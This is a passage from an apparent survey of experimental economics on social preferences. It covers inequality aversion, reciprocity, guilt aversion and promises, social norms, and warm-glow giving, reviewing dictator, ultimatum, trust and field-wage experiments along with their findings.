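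People were much more willing to help when helping didn't leave them behind the other person. In two of the choices in the table, they could give up 100 units to make the other person 400 richer. When this made the payoffs equal, 73% chose to do it, compared with 33% when it put the other person ahead. Charness and Rabin fitted one pair of weights to everyone, including people who were responding to another player's move, and found a β of about 0.42 and an α close to zero. They concluded that earlier researchers had exaggerated the role of inequality reduction. They did not think they had disproved inequality aversion, since Fehr and Schmidt needed only about 40% of people to be inequality averse to explain their results.

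### Economics students and everyone else

Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel found further evidence against inequality aversion. As Fehr and Charness describe the experiment, about 380 economics and business students chose among divisions of money between three people, in which the chooser always received the same amount. Because self-interest could not affect the choice, the researchers could compare three aims: raising the total, which economists call efficiency, helping the worst-off person, and reducing inequality. Raising the total and helping the worst-off both mattered a good deal, but reducing inequality appeared to play no significant role.

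Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied that economics and business students are unusual. They found that most of these students preferred the larger total to the more equal division, while students of other subjects and junior employees of financial firms mostly preferred equality.

This is a serious objection to Engelmann and Strobel's result. It also applies to Andreoni and Miller, and to the Barcelona half of Charness and Rabin's data, since most participants there studied economics or business. But the Berkeley group studied a wider range of fields and was just as willing to give up 25 units, so studying economics can't be the whole explanation, though being a student might be.

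### Testing one motive at a time

Cox and Sadiraj (2010) thought both sides had relied too much on fitting parameters. For *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, they designed three dictator games, each testing a single motive.

In the game that tested inequality aversion, the dictator and the recipient each started with $15, including a $5 fee for turning up. Dictators could send up to $10, and the researchers tripled whatever they sent. Because both players started with the same amount, any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient, so an inequality-averse dictator should have sent nothing. Nineteen of the 30 dictators sent something. The average gift was $3.60, which left dictators with $11.40 and recipients with $25.80. When asked why they gave, givers typically wrote something like "It only cost me $1 to give $3 to the other guy."

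If the weight is fixed, a dictator needs an α of at least 1/4 to send anything at that price, and anyone above 1/4 should send all $10. Half of the dictators sent only part of the money, so a curve again fits better than a fixed weight.

The test of efficiency involved three recipients. The dictator always got $15 and the worst-off recipient always got $5. The other two could receive $11 each, $20 each, or $7 and $38. Only 15% of the 33 dictators chose the last option, which had the largest total, while 70% chose $20 each. Cox and Sadiraj count 85% of choices as evidence against a preference for efficiency. That seems too strong, because the $20 each option had a total $18 higher than the most equal option and only $5 lower than the maximum. The choices do contradict the idea that people care only about the total and the worst-off person.

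In the test of concern for the worst-off, the dictator's payoff and the total were the same in every option. The three recipients could get $5, $20 and $20, or $8, $17 and $20, or $9, $10 and $26. The last option is best for the worst-off person, but 94% of the 32 dictators rejected it. Nearly all of them chose $8, $17 and $20. They were willing to raise the lowest payoff from $5 to $8, but not to raise it by another dollar when the next person would lose $7. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this choice, although it did badly in the other two tests.

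Cox and Sadiraj prefer a curved model in which people always value others' payoffs positively, value them more when the others have less, and would rather have the larger of two unequal payoffs themselves. The model is consistent with 100%, 85% and 88% of the choices in the three games. These figures somewhat overstate how well it fits, because it allows any gift in the first game and two of the three options in the second. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, surveyed the wider literature and doubted that anyone would soon find a usable model that covered all the results.

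### How many people of each type

Researchers can measure both weights for each person and count the types, instead of looking for one model. Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test does this with lists of choices between an equal split and an unequal one. The unequal split puts the chooser behind in some lists and ahead in others.

Suppose the equal split is $10 each, and the alternative gives the other person $15 and the chooser some amount between $8 and $12. A chooser who would accept as little as $9 gives up $1 to make the other person $5 richer, so her α is about 1/6. One who would accept no less than $11 has an α of about −1/4. A list in which the other person gets only $5 measures β in the same way.

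Fehr and Charness collected the results of nine such studies. They also report three studies that used a clustering algorithm. The algorithm groups people who make similar choices and determines the number of groups from the data, so researchers don't have to define the types beforehand.

| Type | Students (5 samples) | General population (4 samples) | General population, clustering (3 samples) |
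|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% | 30–34% |
| Inequality averse | 7–12% | 23–68% | 37–51% |
| Spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% | No separate group |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% | 15–33% |

Students are more often selfish than other people, and much less often inequality averse. This largely settles the dispute, because it explains why experiments on students found little inequality aversion. A Dutch study using a representative sample likewise found that young and educated people minded being behind much less than others did.

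It is less certain how common inequality aversion is outside universities. Two of the four general samples in the middle column come from the same German panel, tested in 2016 and 2018, which had the highest shares, 65% and 68%. The share was 42% in the United States and 23% in Denmark, where altruists outnumbered the inequality averse by two to one. But the clustering study of a different Danish sample found more inequality-averse people (37%) than altruists (30%).

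Some of this instability may come from the test's cutoffs. A person with a positive β and an α of exactly zero counts as an altruist. The average participant in Charness and Rabin's games was very close to that point, and a small error in measuring such a person's α can change whether they count as an altruist or as inequality averse.

Ernst Fehr co-authored the best-known model of inequality aversion, the reply to Engelmann and Strobel, the clustering studies and the leading review of the field. The review's other author, Gary Charness, helped to develop the main rival model, which is some protection against a one-sided account. The German, American and Danish studies that used Kerschbamer's test are better protection, because other teams ran them and also found far more inequality aversion than the student studies had.

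### Averages across studies

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, all obtained by fitting Fehr and Schmidt's formula to data. Converted to the signs used here, the weighted means in the December 2022 version are −0.47 for α (95% interval −0.64 to −0.30) and 0.33 for β (0.27 to 0.40). In July 2022 they had put the means at −0.43 and 0.29.

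The average person in these studies is therefore inequality averse. But the weights depend heavily on the type of experiment. Fehr and Charness, who use a slightly different version of the meta-analysis, give these means:

| | α (behind) | β (ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator games | −0.27 | 0.39 |
| Strategic games, such as the ultimatum game | −0.73 | 0.21 |

These differences are large. A responder with an α of −0.27 would reject ultimatum offers below about $1.75 out of $10, while one with an α of −0.73 would reject offers below about $2.97. Bargaining seems to bring out a strong dislike of being behind. Cooper and Kagel describe an alternating-offer experiment in which 81% of counter-proposals gave the person making them less money than they had just refused.

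Nunnari and Pozzi think that estimates of α from strategic games partly reflect reciprocity, much as Fehr and Schmidt said they could. To explain the lower β in these games, they suggest that people feel worse about being ahead when they alone determine the outcome, as a dictator does. A value learner that estimated α from how people bargain and used it to predict how they give would greatly overestimate how much they resent strangers having more than they do.

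The means also obscure variation in sign, since 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or positive. Among the estimates from non-strategic tasks, the median was +0.07, which indicates mild altruism, but a minority of strongly negative estimates pulled the unweighted mean down to −0.12. Three-quarters of the studies used only college students, so the typical estimate may mostly describe them.

Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation between the two weights (0.04). Researchers can therefore infer almost nothing from people's generosity when ahead about whether they resent being behind, and have to measure α separately.

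### When equal is not fair

In most of these experiments the money came from the experimenter, so nobody had a better claim to it, and an equal split was the obvious fair choice. This changes when people have earned the money. Fehr and Charness cite experiments in which dictators kept more when they had earned the money themselves, and others in which dictators gave more when the recipient had helped earn it.

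Alexander Cappelen and colleagues built an experiment around this in 2007. Each participant started with the same amount of money and chose how much to invest. A random draw decided whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then put participants in pairs, pooled what the two had produced, and asked each to propose a division of the total, as in a dictator game.

Suppose Dora invested 200 at the high return and produced 800, while Emil invested 100 at the low return and produced 200. They have 1,000 to divide.

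| Idea of fairness | Dora's share | Emil's share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: split the product equally | 500 | 500 |
| Inequality averse: equalise final incomes, counting what each kept back | 550 | 450 |
| Liberal egalitarian: reward investment but not luck | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian: each keeps what they produced | 800 | 200 |

If Dora keeps 800, an observer who sees only the payoffs will conclude that she has a low β. She may instead be a libertarian who has handed over exactly what she thinks Emil is due. The observer could find out by testing her when she has produced only 200 of the 1,000. A libertarian would then claim 200, while a greedy person would still want 800. Cappelen's team varied returns and investments across pairs for this reason, and estimated that 43.5% of participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. In a later study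 with Norwegian and German students, the figures were 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%, respectively.

People may also compromise between these ideals. In a 1973 experiment with Austrian army recruits, those who had done 62.5% of the work asked for 54.5% of the money on average, while their partners, who had done 37.5%, asked for 42.7%. Both requests fell between an equal split and one proportional to the work done.

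The liberal egalitarian view resembles a prominent theory of equality of opportunity. As Fehr and Charness summarise it, the economists Roemer and Trannoy argue that people should be held responsible only for what they can control. On that view, there is no moral reason to redistribute income that comes entirely from effort, but income that comes partly from luck should be open to redistribution. Fehr and Charness also stress that luck affects people's views of fairness very differently across cultures, so weights measured in one country with windfall money may not reliably predict how people elsewhere would divide their wages.

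The same issue arises in politics. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *What do people value in equality?* that inequality has grown within countries while demand for redistribution has stagnated, even among people with the lowest incomes. If those people simply disliked having less than others, they should want more redistribution as the gap widens. But they may not if they think richer people earned what they have.

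## Changing intentions and expectations: reciprocity, guilt and norms

Changing the price of giving reveals how much people care about each other's payoffs, but little about reciprocity or guilt aversion, which depend on what people believe about each other. To test those motives, experimenters keep the payoffs fixed and change what the other person meant or expects. If people then choose differently, they must care about something besides who gets what.

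### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used an ultimatum game in which the proposer could choose from at most two offers. One was always (8, 2), meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the other was (5, 5), 44% of responders rejected (8, 2). When the proposer had no alternative, only 18% rejected it, according to Fehr and Charness. When the alternative was (10, 0), which made (8, 2) the kinder offer, 9% rejected it, according to Fehr and Schmidt's (2006) survey of the field, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*.

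No purely distributional model can produce these differences, because the responder chooses between the same two pairs of payoffs every time. With fixed weights, a responder rejects (8, 2) if α is below −1/3, so the share of people with such an α would have to be 44% in the first version, 18% in the second and 9% in the third. Allowing for mistakes doesn't explain the differences either, because the logit rule gives the same probability of rejection whenever the values are the same.

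In Charness and Rabin's version of this choice, which had no proposer, nobody rejected the unequal split. If a value learner recorded only payoffs, its data would show people sometimes paying to hurt others and sometimes not, and it would probably treat the difference as noise.

Both reciprocity and disappointment explain the pattern. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) study a theory in which responders become frustrated when an offer pays less than they expected, and may reject it in anger. If (5, 5) is possible, a responder may hope for 5 and then be offered 2. If (8, 2) is the only possible offer, the responder has nothing better to hope for. So changing the alternatives changes the responder's expectations as well as the proposer's apparent intentions.

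Other experiments test whether responders reject offers because they want to punish the proposer or because they want to close the gap. Fehr and Schmidt describe one in which rejecting (8, 2) cost each player 2, leaving them with 6 and 0. The gap stayed at 6, so rejecting the offer did not reduce inequality. Under fixed weights, rejecting it lowers the responder's utility by exactly 2, whatever α is. Yet 19% of responders rejected the offer, compared with 56% in the ordinary game.

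Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of rejections reflect a pure taste for punishment. The true share may be higher, because punishment was also less effective in the new version. A responder who gave up 2 reduced the proposer's payoff by 8 in the ordinary game but by only 2 in the new version.

John Kagel and colleagues had players divide 100 chips, each worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, and varied whether the proposer knew this. An equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the different values. They seemed to find the same division of money less offensive when the proposer might have thought it was fair.

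### Replacing the other player with a random device

If a random device makes the offer, there are no intentions to punish or reward. Sally Blount first tried this with the ultimatum game in 1995. Responders would accept less from a computer that generated offers at random than from a proposer. But their demands didn't fall significantly when a third party made the offer, even though the third party had nothing to gain from a low one.

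Fehr and Schmidt suspect that flaws in the experiment explain this puzzling result. In two of the three treatments, people had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning which role they would have. In another treatment, Blount told responders that they were facing real proposers, but the experimenters had made the offers.

In *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps*, Offerman (2002) gave the first player a choice between clearly helping and clearly hurting the second. The second player could then spend 1 unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by 4. In the control condition, random selection replaced the first player's choice.

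| Second player's response | After a person's choice | After a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Punished harm | 83% | 17% |
| Rewarded help | 75% | 50% |

Each condition had only 12 observations, so these percentages amount to 10 people against 2 for punishment and 9 against 6 for rewards. The difference in punishment is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference in rewards is not. Offerman also asked players about their emotions. Deliberate harm provoked much stronger negative feelings than accidental harm, whereas deliberate and accidental help felt about equally good.

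Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, ran a larger experiment with 112 students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics. Both players started with 12 points. The first could take up to 6 points from the second, or give up to 6, which the experimenters tripled. The second could then transfer up to 18 points to the first, or spend up to 6 points to destroy three times as many of the first player's. In one treatment, the first player decided how much to give or take. In the other, an experimenter determined this by rolling two dice in front of each second player.

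The researchers designed the dice treatment to rule out several other explanations. The dice produced each move about as often as people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and second players in both treatments saw these frequencies. Different expectations about the first move, and disappointment when they weren't met, therefore can't easily explain a difference in response. Rewards were one-for-one transfers, so nobody could reward the first player merely to increase the total payoff. Second players also had to state a response to every possible move in advance, so the researchers could compare punishment and reward in the same person.

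The rival theories made different predictions for the dice treatment. If only payoffs matter, second players should respond to dice exactly as they respond to people. If only intentions matter, they should neither reward nor punish the first player for a roll of the dice. If both matter, they should respond to dice, but more weakly than they do to people.

| First player's move | Average change the second player made to the first player's payoff, when a person chose | The same, when dice chose |
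|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 points | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 points | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Gives 4 points | +4.58 | +1.65 |
| Gives 6 points | +6.55 | +1.39 |

The third prediction did best. For each extra point the first player gave, second players raised that player's payoff by about 1.2 points when a person chose the amount and by about 0.3 points when dice did, so roughly a quarter of the response remained when no intention was involved. The evidence for that remainder is fairly weak, since it is significant only at the 10% level, and the median second player did not respond to the dice.

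When the first player chose to take 6 points, at least a quarter of second players said they would spend all 6 of their remaining points to reduce the first player from 18 to zero. When dice determined the first player's move, 30% of second players never rewarded or punished the first player, but nobody was that selfish when the first player chose. Some people who looked entirely selfish in the dice treatment would therefore probably have looked reciprocal in the other.

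Rewarding and punishing don't always go together. When a person made the first move, 40% of second players did both, 21% only rewarded, 15% only punished, and the rest followed no clear pattern. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012) also disputes the idea that rewarding and punishing are inseparable parts of a single preference for fairness. We therefore can't assume that a person who turns down an unfair offer will also repay a favour.

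Intentions may also matter less outside universities. Charles Bellemare and colleagues ran ultimatum games with deliberate and random offers in a representative Dutch sample, and found that inequality aversion tended to matter more than intentions. Fehr and Charness also cite anthropologists who asked people in different societies to judge accidental and deliberate harm. Intentions were important in Western populations and less so in many others.

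### Do people reward kindness?

Evidence that people reward kindness is much more mixed than evidence that they punish unkindness. Charness (1998), in *Attribution and Reciprocity in a Simulated Labor Market*, tested whether workers reward high wages because employers choose to pay them. Sixty-one students at Berkeley played employees, and each received ten wages from different employers. The employers set the wages in some sessions, while in others the wages came from a bingo cage or the experimenter. Employees then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. Any effort above the minimum cost them money and raised the employer's earnings.

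| Wage | Average effort when the employer chose | When a bingo cage chose | When the experimenter chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–59 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60 or more | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In Charness's experiment, employees worked harder for higher wages even when the wages were drawn at random from a bingo cage. Reciprocity can't explain this, since the employer hadn't chosen the wage, but employees may have wanted to share with an employer who had ended up with less. Charness attributes about 20% of the relationship between wages and effort to the employer's having chosen the wage, or 38% excluding all cases of minimum effort.

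Much of the effect of intentions came from employees punishing low wages. When employers chose wages below 40, employees made more than the minimum effort in only 2 of 50 cases. When the bingo cage or the experimenter chose such wages, employees did so in 17 of 66.

James Cox used three games to separate the motives in the trust game. The first was an ordinary trust game, in which each player started with $10 and the experimenter tripled whatever the first player sent. In the second, the recipient couldn't send anything back, so first players who sent money could not be hoping for a return. The difference between the amounts people sent in these two games therefore measures trust rather than generosity.

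In the third game, the experimenter gave each pair the unequal amounts that a first player's decision had produced in the trust game, and the second player decided how much to hand over. The second player faced the same payoffs but owed the first player nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that second players returned roughly a third more in the trust game than in this one. So about three-quarters of what looked like repayment of trust was money they would have given even if no one had trusted them.

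Other experiments gave conflicting results on even this modest effect. Gary Bolton and colleagues let a first player give up 100 units to make the second player 400 richer. Second players were, if anything, slightly more generous when the first player had been forced to make an ordinary choice. Fehr and Charness think few participants would have noticed any kindness, because the experiment presented the choices in a complicated table of payoffs. Kevin McCabe and colleagues used a simpler game, in which two-thirds of second players were kind after a voluntary kindness but only one-third after a forced one.

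### Surprise wages in real jobs

Field experiments test the same idea on people who don't know they are in a study. Uri Gneezy and John List advertised six hours of work at $10 or $12 an hour, depending on the job, and unexpectedly paid some workers $20 an hour. In the first 90 minutes, these workers produced 27% more than workers who received the advertised wage. The difference fell to 11% in the next 90 minutes, and to 1% and 2% in the two periods after lunch. Gneezy and List concluded that reciprocity is weak and short-lived.

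Fehr and Charness object that the researchers never asked whether workers saw the raise as kind. The going rate for such work was about $8.50, so the advertised wage was already generous. Workers may also have thought the employer was rich, or had made a mistake in the advertisement. Reciprocity theory predicts a response to perceived kindness, so a $20 wage that nobody sees as kind should have no effect.

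The objection is reasonable, but if researchers measure kindness only by how hard people work, they can explain any disappointing result by saying that workers didn't find the gift kind. Alain Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring perceived fairness separately and identifying reciprocal workers in a laboratory experiment. Higher pay increased effort among workers who had reciprocal preferences and thought the raise made their pay fairer. This pattern is better evidence for reciprocity than a rise in output alone.

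Sebastian Kube and colleagues varied the gift for a three-hour job. The advertised pay could mean €12 an hour or €12 in total, so the useful comparison is between gifts of equal value.

Some workers received an unexpected €7 in cash, and others received a thermos bottle worth €7. The bottle raised productivity by about 25% and the cash by only about 5%. Kube's team didn't measure perceived kindness either, but the bottle was wrapped, so workers almost certainly recognized it as a deliberate gift.

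The same researchers advertised a job with a "projected" wage of €15 an hour, then paid some workers €10 and others €20. Productivity fell by 21% after the cut and stayed down, while the raise had almost no effect. The cut may have seemed unkind, but it also disappointed an expectation, so reciprocity and frustration again predict the same response.

Larger pay rises in ordinary employment have had little lasting effect. A substantial pay rise for teachers in Indonesia improved neither their pupils' test scores nor their own. Plantation workers in India produced much more for three or four months after a large rise in fixed wages, but their output then returned to its old level. These studies are weaker tests of reciprocity, because workers and employers had a continuing relationship and other reasons to behave as they did.

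Fehr and Charness suggest that inequality aversion explains why gifts work better in the laboratory. A high wage in the usual experiment leaves the worker richer than the employer, and the worker can reduce the gap by making more effort. An employee of a charity or a large firm has no individual employer to compare themselves with. This explanation fits Charness's finding that employees responded to high wages drawn from a bingo cage almost as strongly as to high wages set by an employer.

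### Promises and guilt

Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy first tested guilt aversion with a game about a lost wallet. The finder could keep the money in it or leave it for the owner, who could then pay a reward out of 20 units. Owners who thought finders expected more also paid more. Guilt aversion predicts this correlation, but a social norm of rewarding finders would also produce it by raising both rewards and expectations.

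Charness and Dufwenberg then studied promises. Player 2 could first send player 1 a message. Player 1 could then refuse to trade, which gave both players 5, or trust player 2. If trusted, player 2 could take 14 and leave player 1 with nothing, or share. Sharing gave player 2 a certain 10 and player 1 a 5/6 chance of 12, so a player 1 who got nothing couldn't tell bad luck from betrayal.

Many second players promised to share. When they made a promise, 79% of first players trusted them and 79% of second players shared. Without a promise, 37% trusted and 33% shared. Promises didn't change the payoffs, so a distributional model can't explain why they would affect anyone's decision to share.

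Guilt aversion can explain why a promise might make player 2 share. Player 2 gains an extra 4 by grabbing. If player 2 thinks player 1 puts a probability p on sharing, player 1 expects 10p on average, and grabbing lets them down by that amount. With a guilt sensitivity of 0.7, player 2 shares if 0.7 × 10p is more than 4, which means p is above about 57%. On average, second players who shared thought player 1 put the probability of sharing at 67%, while those who grabbed thought player 1 put it at 43%. A promise could therefore work by raising p.

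This pattern has two other explanations. The experimenters didn't decide who made promises, so people who already intended to share may have been more willing to promise. Beliefs may also follow choices instead of causing them. Someone who has decided to grab may assume that player 1 saw it coming, or may say so afterwards to make the decision look better.

Christoph Vanberg raised a third possibility, that people keep promises because they feel obliged to, whatever the other person expects. In his 2008 experiment, pairs exchanged messages, and then he gave some of the players new partners. The players deciding whether to share knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partners had received. The new partners didn't know that anything had changed.

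Suppose Flora promises to share with Gus, and Hugo promises to share with Iris. Vanberg then pairs Flora with Iris. Iris expects as much as Gus did, because she has a promise from Hugo and thinks he is still her partner. If Flora is guilt averse, she should share with Iris as readily as with Gus. If she instead cares about keeping her word, her promise gives her no reason to share with Iris, because she made it to Gus.

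About three-quarters of players who had made a promise kept it when they stayed with the same partner. Only a little over half shared with a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, although they thought these partners had similarly high expectations. People seem to care about keeping their own promises, not only about what others expect.

### Changing expectations directly

Experimenters can separate expectations from choices by asking recipients what they expect and telling the dictator before the dictator decides. This supplies the dictator's second-order belief, so experimenters don't have to ask for it. Fehr and Charness cite two studies in which dictators gave more to people who expected more, and two that found no such relationship.

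Disclosing recipients' expectations to dictators also creates problems. A dictator can learn something from a recipient's expectation about what people consider normal, so a dictator who follows it may be complying with a norm. Dictators may also wonder why the experimenter is giving them this information, or suspect that recipients exaggerated their expectations to get more.

Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer randomly varied expectations in a version of the promise game in which player 2 might not get the chance to share. After player 1 had decided to trust, a random draw selected either a reliable device, which gave player 2 the option to share with probability 5/6, or an unreliable one, which did so with probability 1/6. Both players learned which device they had, so player 2 knew that player 1 could expect much more with the reliable one.

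When player 2 got the option to share, the payoffs were the same with either device. Guilt aversion predicts more sharing with the reliable device, whether or not player 2 has made a promise. If people keep promises simply out of a sense of obligation, a promise should matter equally with both devices. People who had promised to share did so more often with the reliable device, but the device made no difference to people who had sent an empty message or none at all.

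This result contradicts both theories in their simplest form. People may feel guilty mainly about disappointing expectations they raised themselves, which would fit both this result and Vanberg's experiment. Flora did nothing to raise Iris's expectations. Fehr and Charness similarly regard guilt and commitment as complementary explanations. But if guilt usually requires a promise, it can't explain much of the giving in an ordinary dictator game, where nobody promises anything.

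### Measuring norms separately

Norms make many of these experiments harder to interpret. Owners may reward finders because that is the custom, and a dictator may take a stranger's expectations as evidence of what most people do.

Krupka and Weber's method of measuring the norm separately from the gifts, which they published in 2013, is now widely used. It works as follows:

1. A group of raters reads a description of a game, such as the dictator game, and a list of everything the dictator could do.
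2. The raters judge how socially appropriate each action is, on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". The instructions define an appropriate action as one that most people would agree is right.
3. The experimenters select one action at random and pay each rater whose answer matches the most common answer in the session.
4. They convert the ratings into numbers from −1 to 1 and average them, which gives each action a score.
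5. Other people play the game for money, and the researchers estimate how much these players will give up to take an action with a higher score.

The payment turns the rating task into a coordination game. Raters earn nothing by reporting an unusual personal opinion, so they have a reason to report what they think everyone else considers appropriate.

Krupka and Weber compared two dictator games with the same possible final payoffs. In the standard version, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the other, each started with $5 and the dictator could give money or take it. Raters considered it worse to take the recipient's $5 than to give nothing out of $10, although both leave the dictator with $10. Dictators were more likely to choose an equal split in the version that allowed taking.

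A simple example shows how a norm model can predict this. Suppose an equal split has an appropriateness score of 1, and ending up with all $10 has a score of −0.6 when the dictator fails to give and −1 when the dictator takes. In both versions, the dictator gets $5 more by having everything than by splitting equally. A dictator who values each point of appropriateness at $2.80 would lose 1.6 × $2.80 = $4.48 worth by giving nothing. That is less than the $5 gain, so they would keep the money. Taking would lose them 2 × $2.80 = $5.60 worth, which is more than the gain, so they would leave the equal split alone.

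A weakness of the method is that raters could coordinate on something other than the norm, such as the answer that stands out most. Francesco Fallucchi and Daniele Nosenzo tested this in 2022 by giving more than 3,000 people other obvious ways to match their answers. The method held up well, especially when there was a clear norm to report. This supports using the scores as a measure of norms, but it doesn't prove that norms cause giving. For example, changing "give" to "take" may also change how much the recipient expects.

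The scores also don't measure how much a particular person cares about norms. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measured this with a task that involved no other people. Each participant guided a figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. The instructions were to wait for green, but participants could walk on, and waiting cost them money. Altruism and inequality aversion give no reason to wait in this task, so the researchers used waiting time to measure willingness to follow rules.

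People who waited longer at the traffic lights tended to be more generous in other games. The researchers also grouped participants by waiting time for a public goods game, without telling them. Groups of rule-followers sustained their contributions, while contributions in groups of rule-breakers declined in the usual way. This is a correlation, and people who obey an experimenter's rule about traffic lights may differ from others in many ways. But it suggests that some contributors are following a rule about cooperation and would follow a different rule if they thought one applied.

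Later work confirms that many people follow pointless rules. In *Why People Follow Rules* (2025), Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo report online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic versions, 55% to 70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary and costly rule, even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody.

### Changing the name of an option

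Valerio Capraro and David Rand tested moral preferences by changing only the labels on a choice. In their trade-off game, published in 2018, one person chose between two ways of dividing money among themselves and two others. One option gave everyone the same amount, and the other gave a larger total, divided unequally. The wording presented the equal option as morally right to some participants and the option with the larger total as morally right to others.

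The labels changed which option people tended to choose. Someone who simply dislikes inequality should choose the equal division whatever it is called, and the labels should not affect someone who wants to maximise the total either.

Capraro and Rand also had participants play a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. People who chose the option labelled moral were more generous or cooperative in this other game, whether the label was on the equal option or the one with the larger total. A researcher who used only one wording might have concluded that generous people care about equality, or that they care about the total, depending on which option was labelled moral.

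Ben Tappin and Capraro pointed out later that year that the original experiment had not separated some of these motives. The option with the larger total also paid the chooser more, so a preference for it could be self-interest. The design also confounded a preference for doing the right thing with a preference for taking action. They corrected these problems in a new experiment with 801 participants, and registered their plan in advance. People who chose the option with the moral label again gave more in the dictator game. It made little difference whether the wording praised one option or condemned the other.

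These experiments are strong evidence that payoffs alone don't explain giving, but payoffs still matter. The sums were small, and a label can easily change a choice between two options that a person finds about equally attractive. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, people gave more when giving was cheaper, even though the wording stayed the same. Participants may also infer from a label which choice the experimenter approves of. Someone who picks the option described as fair may want to do what is right or to look good to whoever reads the data.

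## Changing who gives, who watches and who can leave: warm glow, image and social pressure

People who give to look good, or for a warm glow, want something for themselves. Experimenters can separate these motives from concern for the recipient by changing something that matters to only one kind of giver. They can have someone else pay, hide the gift, or let people leave before anyone asks them for money.

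### How other people's gifts affect one's own

A pure altruist who is taxed to fund the recipient should reduce her own giving by the amount of the tax, as in the puzzle behind Andreoni's theory of warm glow. If she has w dollars and other people give R, what she keeps (x) and what the recipient gets in total (G) must add up to w + R. She is in effect dividing that sum, and a tax that moves $6 from w to R doesn't change it.

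Someone who gives only for warm glow cares about x and her own gift, g. The tax makes her poorer, so she may give a little less, but she has no reason to cut her gift by the full $6.

Take an altruist who wants the recipient to have half of the combined sum, and a warm-glow giver who likes to give away half of her own money:

| Donor's money | Others give | Altruist gives | Warm-glow giver gives |
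|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $4 | $18 | $20 |
| $40 | $10 | $15 | $20 |
| $34 | $10 | $12 | $17 |

Crowd-out is the fraction of the tax that a donor subtracts from her gift. Between the first and last rows, it is 100% for the altruist and 50% for the warm-glow giver.

Gary Bolton and Elena Katok tested for pure altruism with two dictator games. In one, the dictator started with $18 and the recipient with $2, and in the other they started with $15 and $5. Pure altruists would have given $3 less in the second game. Giving fell by only 74% of that amount, so the dictators were not all pure altruists.

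Eckel, Grossman and Johnston ran a similar comparison with charities as recipients, and also varied how they explained the starting amounts. When they only announced the amounts, the charity's extra $3 did not crowd out gifts. When they told people that everyone had begun with $20 and that a tax had paid for the charity's share, crowd-out was complete. Any given gift led to the same payoffs under both descriptions, so a pure altruist would have given the same amount. People who knew about the tax may have got some warm glow from it, or felt that paying it had already fulfilled their duty.

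### A gift that makes no difference

The most direct test of warm glow is to fix what the charity receives. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, let 144 students each choose a charity from a list of ten. The experimenter would send it $10, and the student also had $10 to keep or pass on (both amounts were $15 in one session). For every dollar the student passed on, the experimenter sent a dollar less, so the charity got the same total whatever the student gave, and a pure altruist would keep everything.

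The only mistake a student could make by misunderstanding this rule was to give. Crumpler and Grossman therefore focused on the 102 students who later answered a question about it correctly. Of these, 57% gave something, and the average gift was 21% of the money.

Some misunderstanding may have remained. In the first two sessions, 77% of the students who understood the rule gave. In later sessions, where a short quiz just before the decision reminded people that their gift would change nothing, 51% gave. The early sessions also let students put their names on the letter to the charity, so a wish for recognition could explain some of the difference. However, the average gift did not fall, going from 19% of the money in the early sessions to 21% in the later ones.

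A more serious problem is that each dollar students passed saved the experimenter a dollar. They may have felt generous towards the person running the session, or thought that this person wanted them to give. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) tested this by comparing the same design with a game in which the experimenters were the recipients. In the version published in 2014, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos reported that people gave about as much to the experimenters as to a charity whose total could not change. The design therefore isolates warm glow less well than it seems to.

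Crumpler and Grossman compared their 21% with the 30% to 49% that people gave in similar experiments where gifts did increase the charity's income, and concluded that warm glow motivates a substantial part of all giving. That comparison assumes that warm glow and the desire to increase the charity's income simply add up. Experiments that measure both motives in the same person suggest a much smaller role for warm glow.

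### Measuring crowd-out twice

A single measurement of crowd-out can't reveal how strong each motive is. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show this with the formula

U = (1 − m − n)·ln x + m·ln G + n·ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm, m is the weight on what the recipient gets in total and n is the weight on the donor's own gift. Suppose a donor has $40 and others give $10. Crowd-out is then 80% if m is 0.40 and n is 0.10. It is also 80% if m and n are both 0.35, and if m is zero and n is 0.80. The last of these donors is not an altruist at all.

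Researchers can distinguish them by measuring crowd-out again after others have given more. Each extra dollar then does the recipient less good, which weakens the altruistic reason for giving but not the warm glow. For the donor with weights of 0.40 and 0.10, crowd-out falls from 80% when others give $10 to about 46% when they give $40, while for a pure altruist it stays at 100%.

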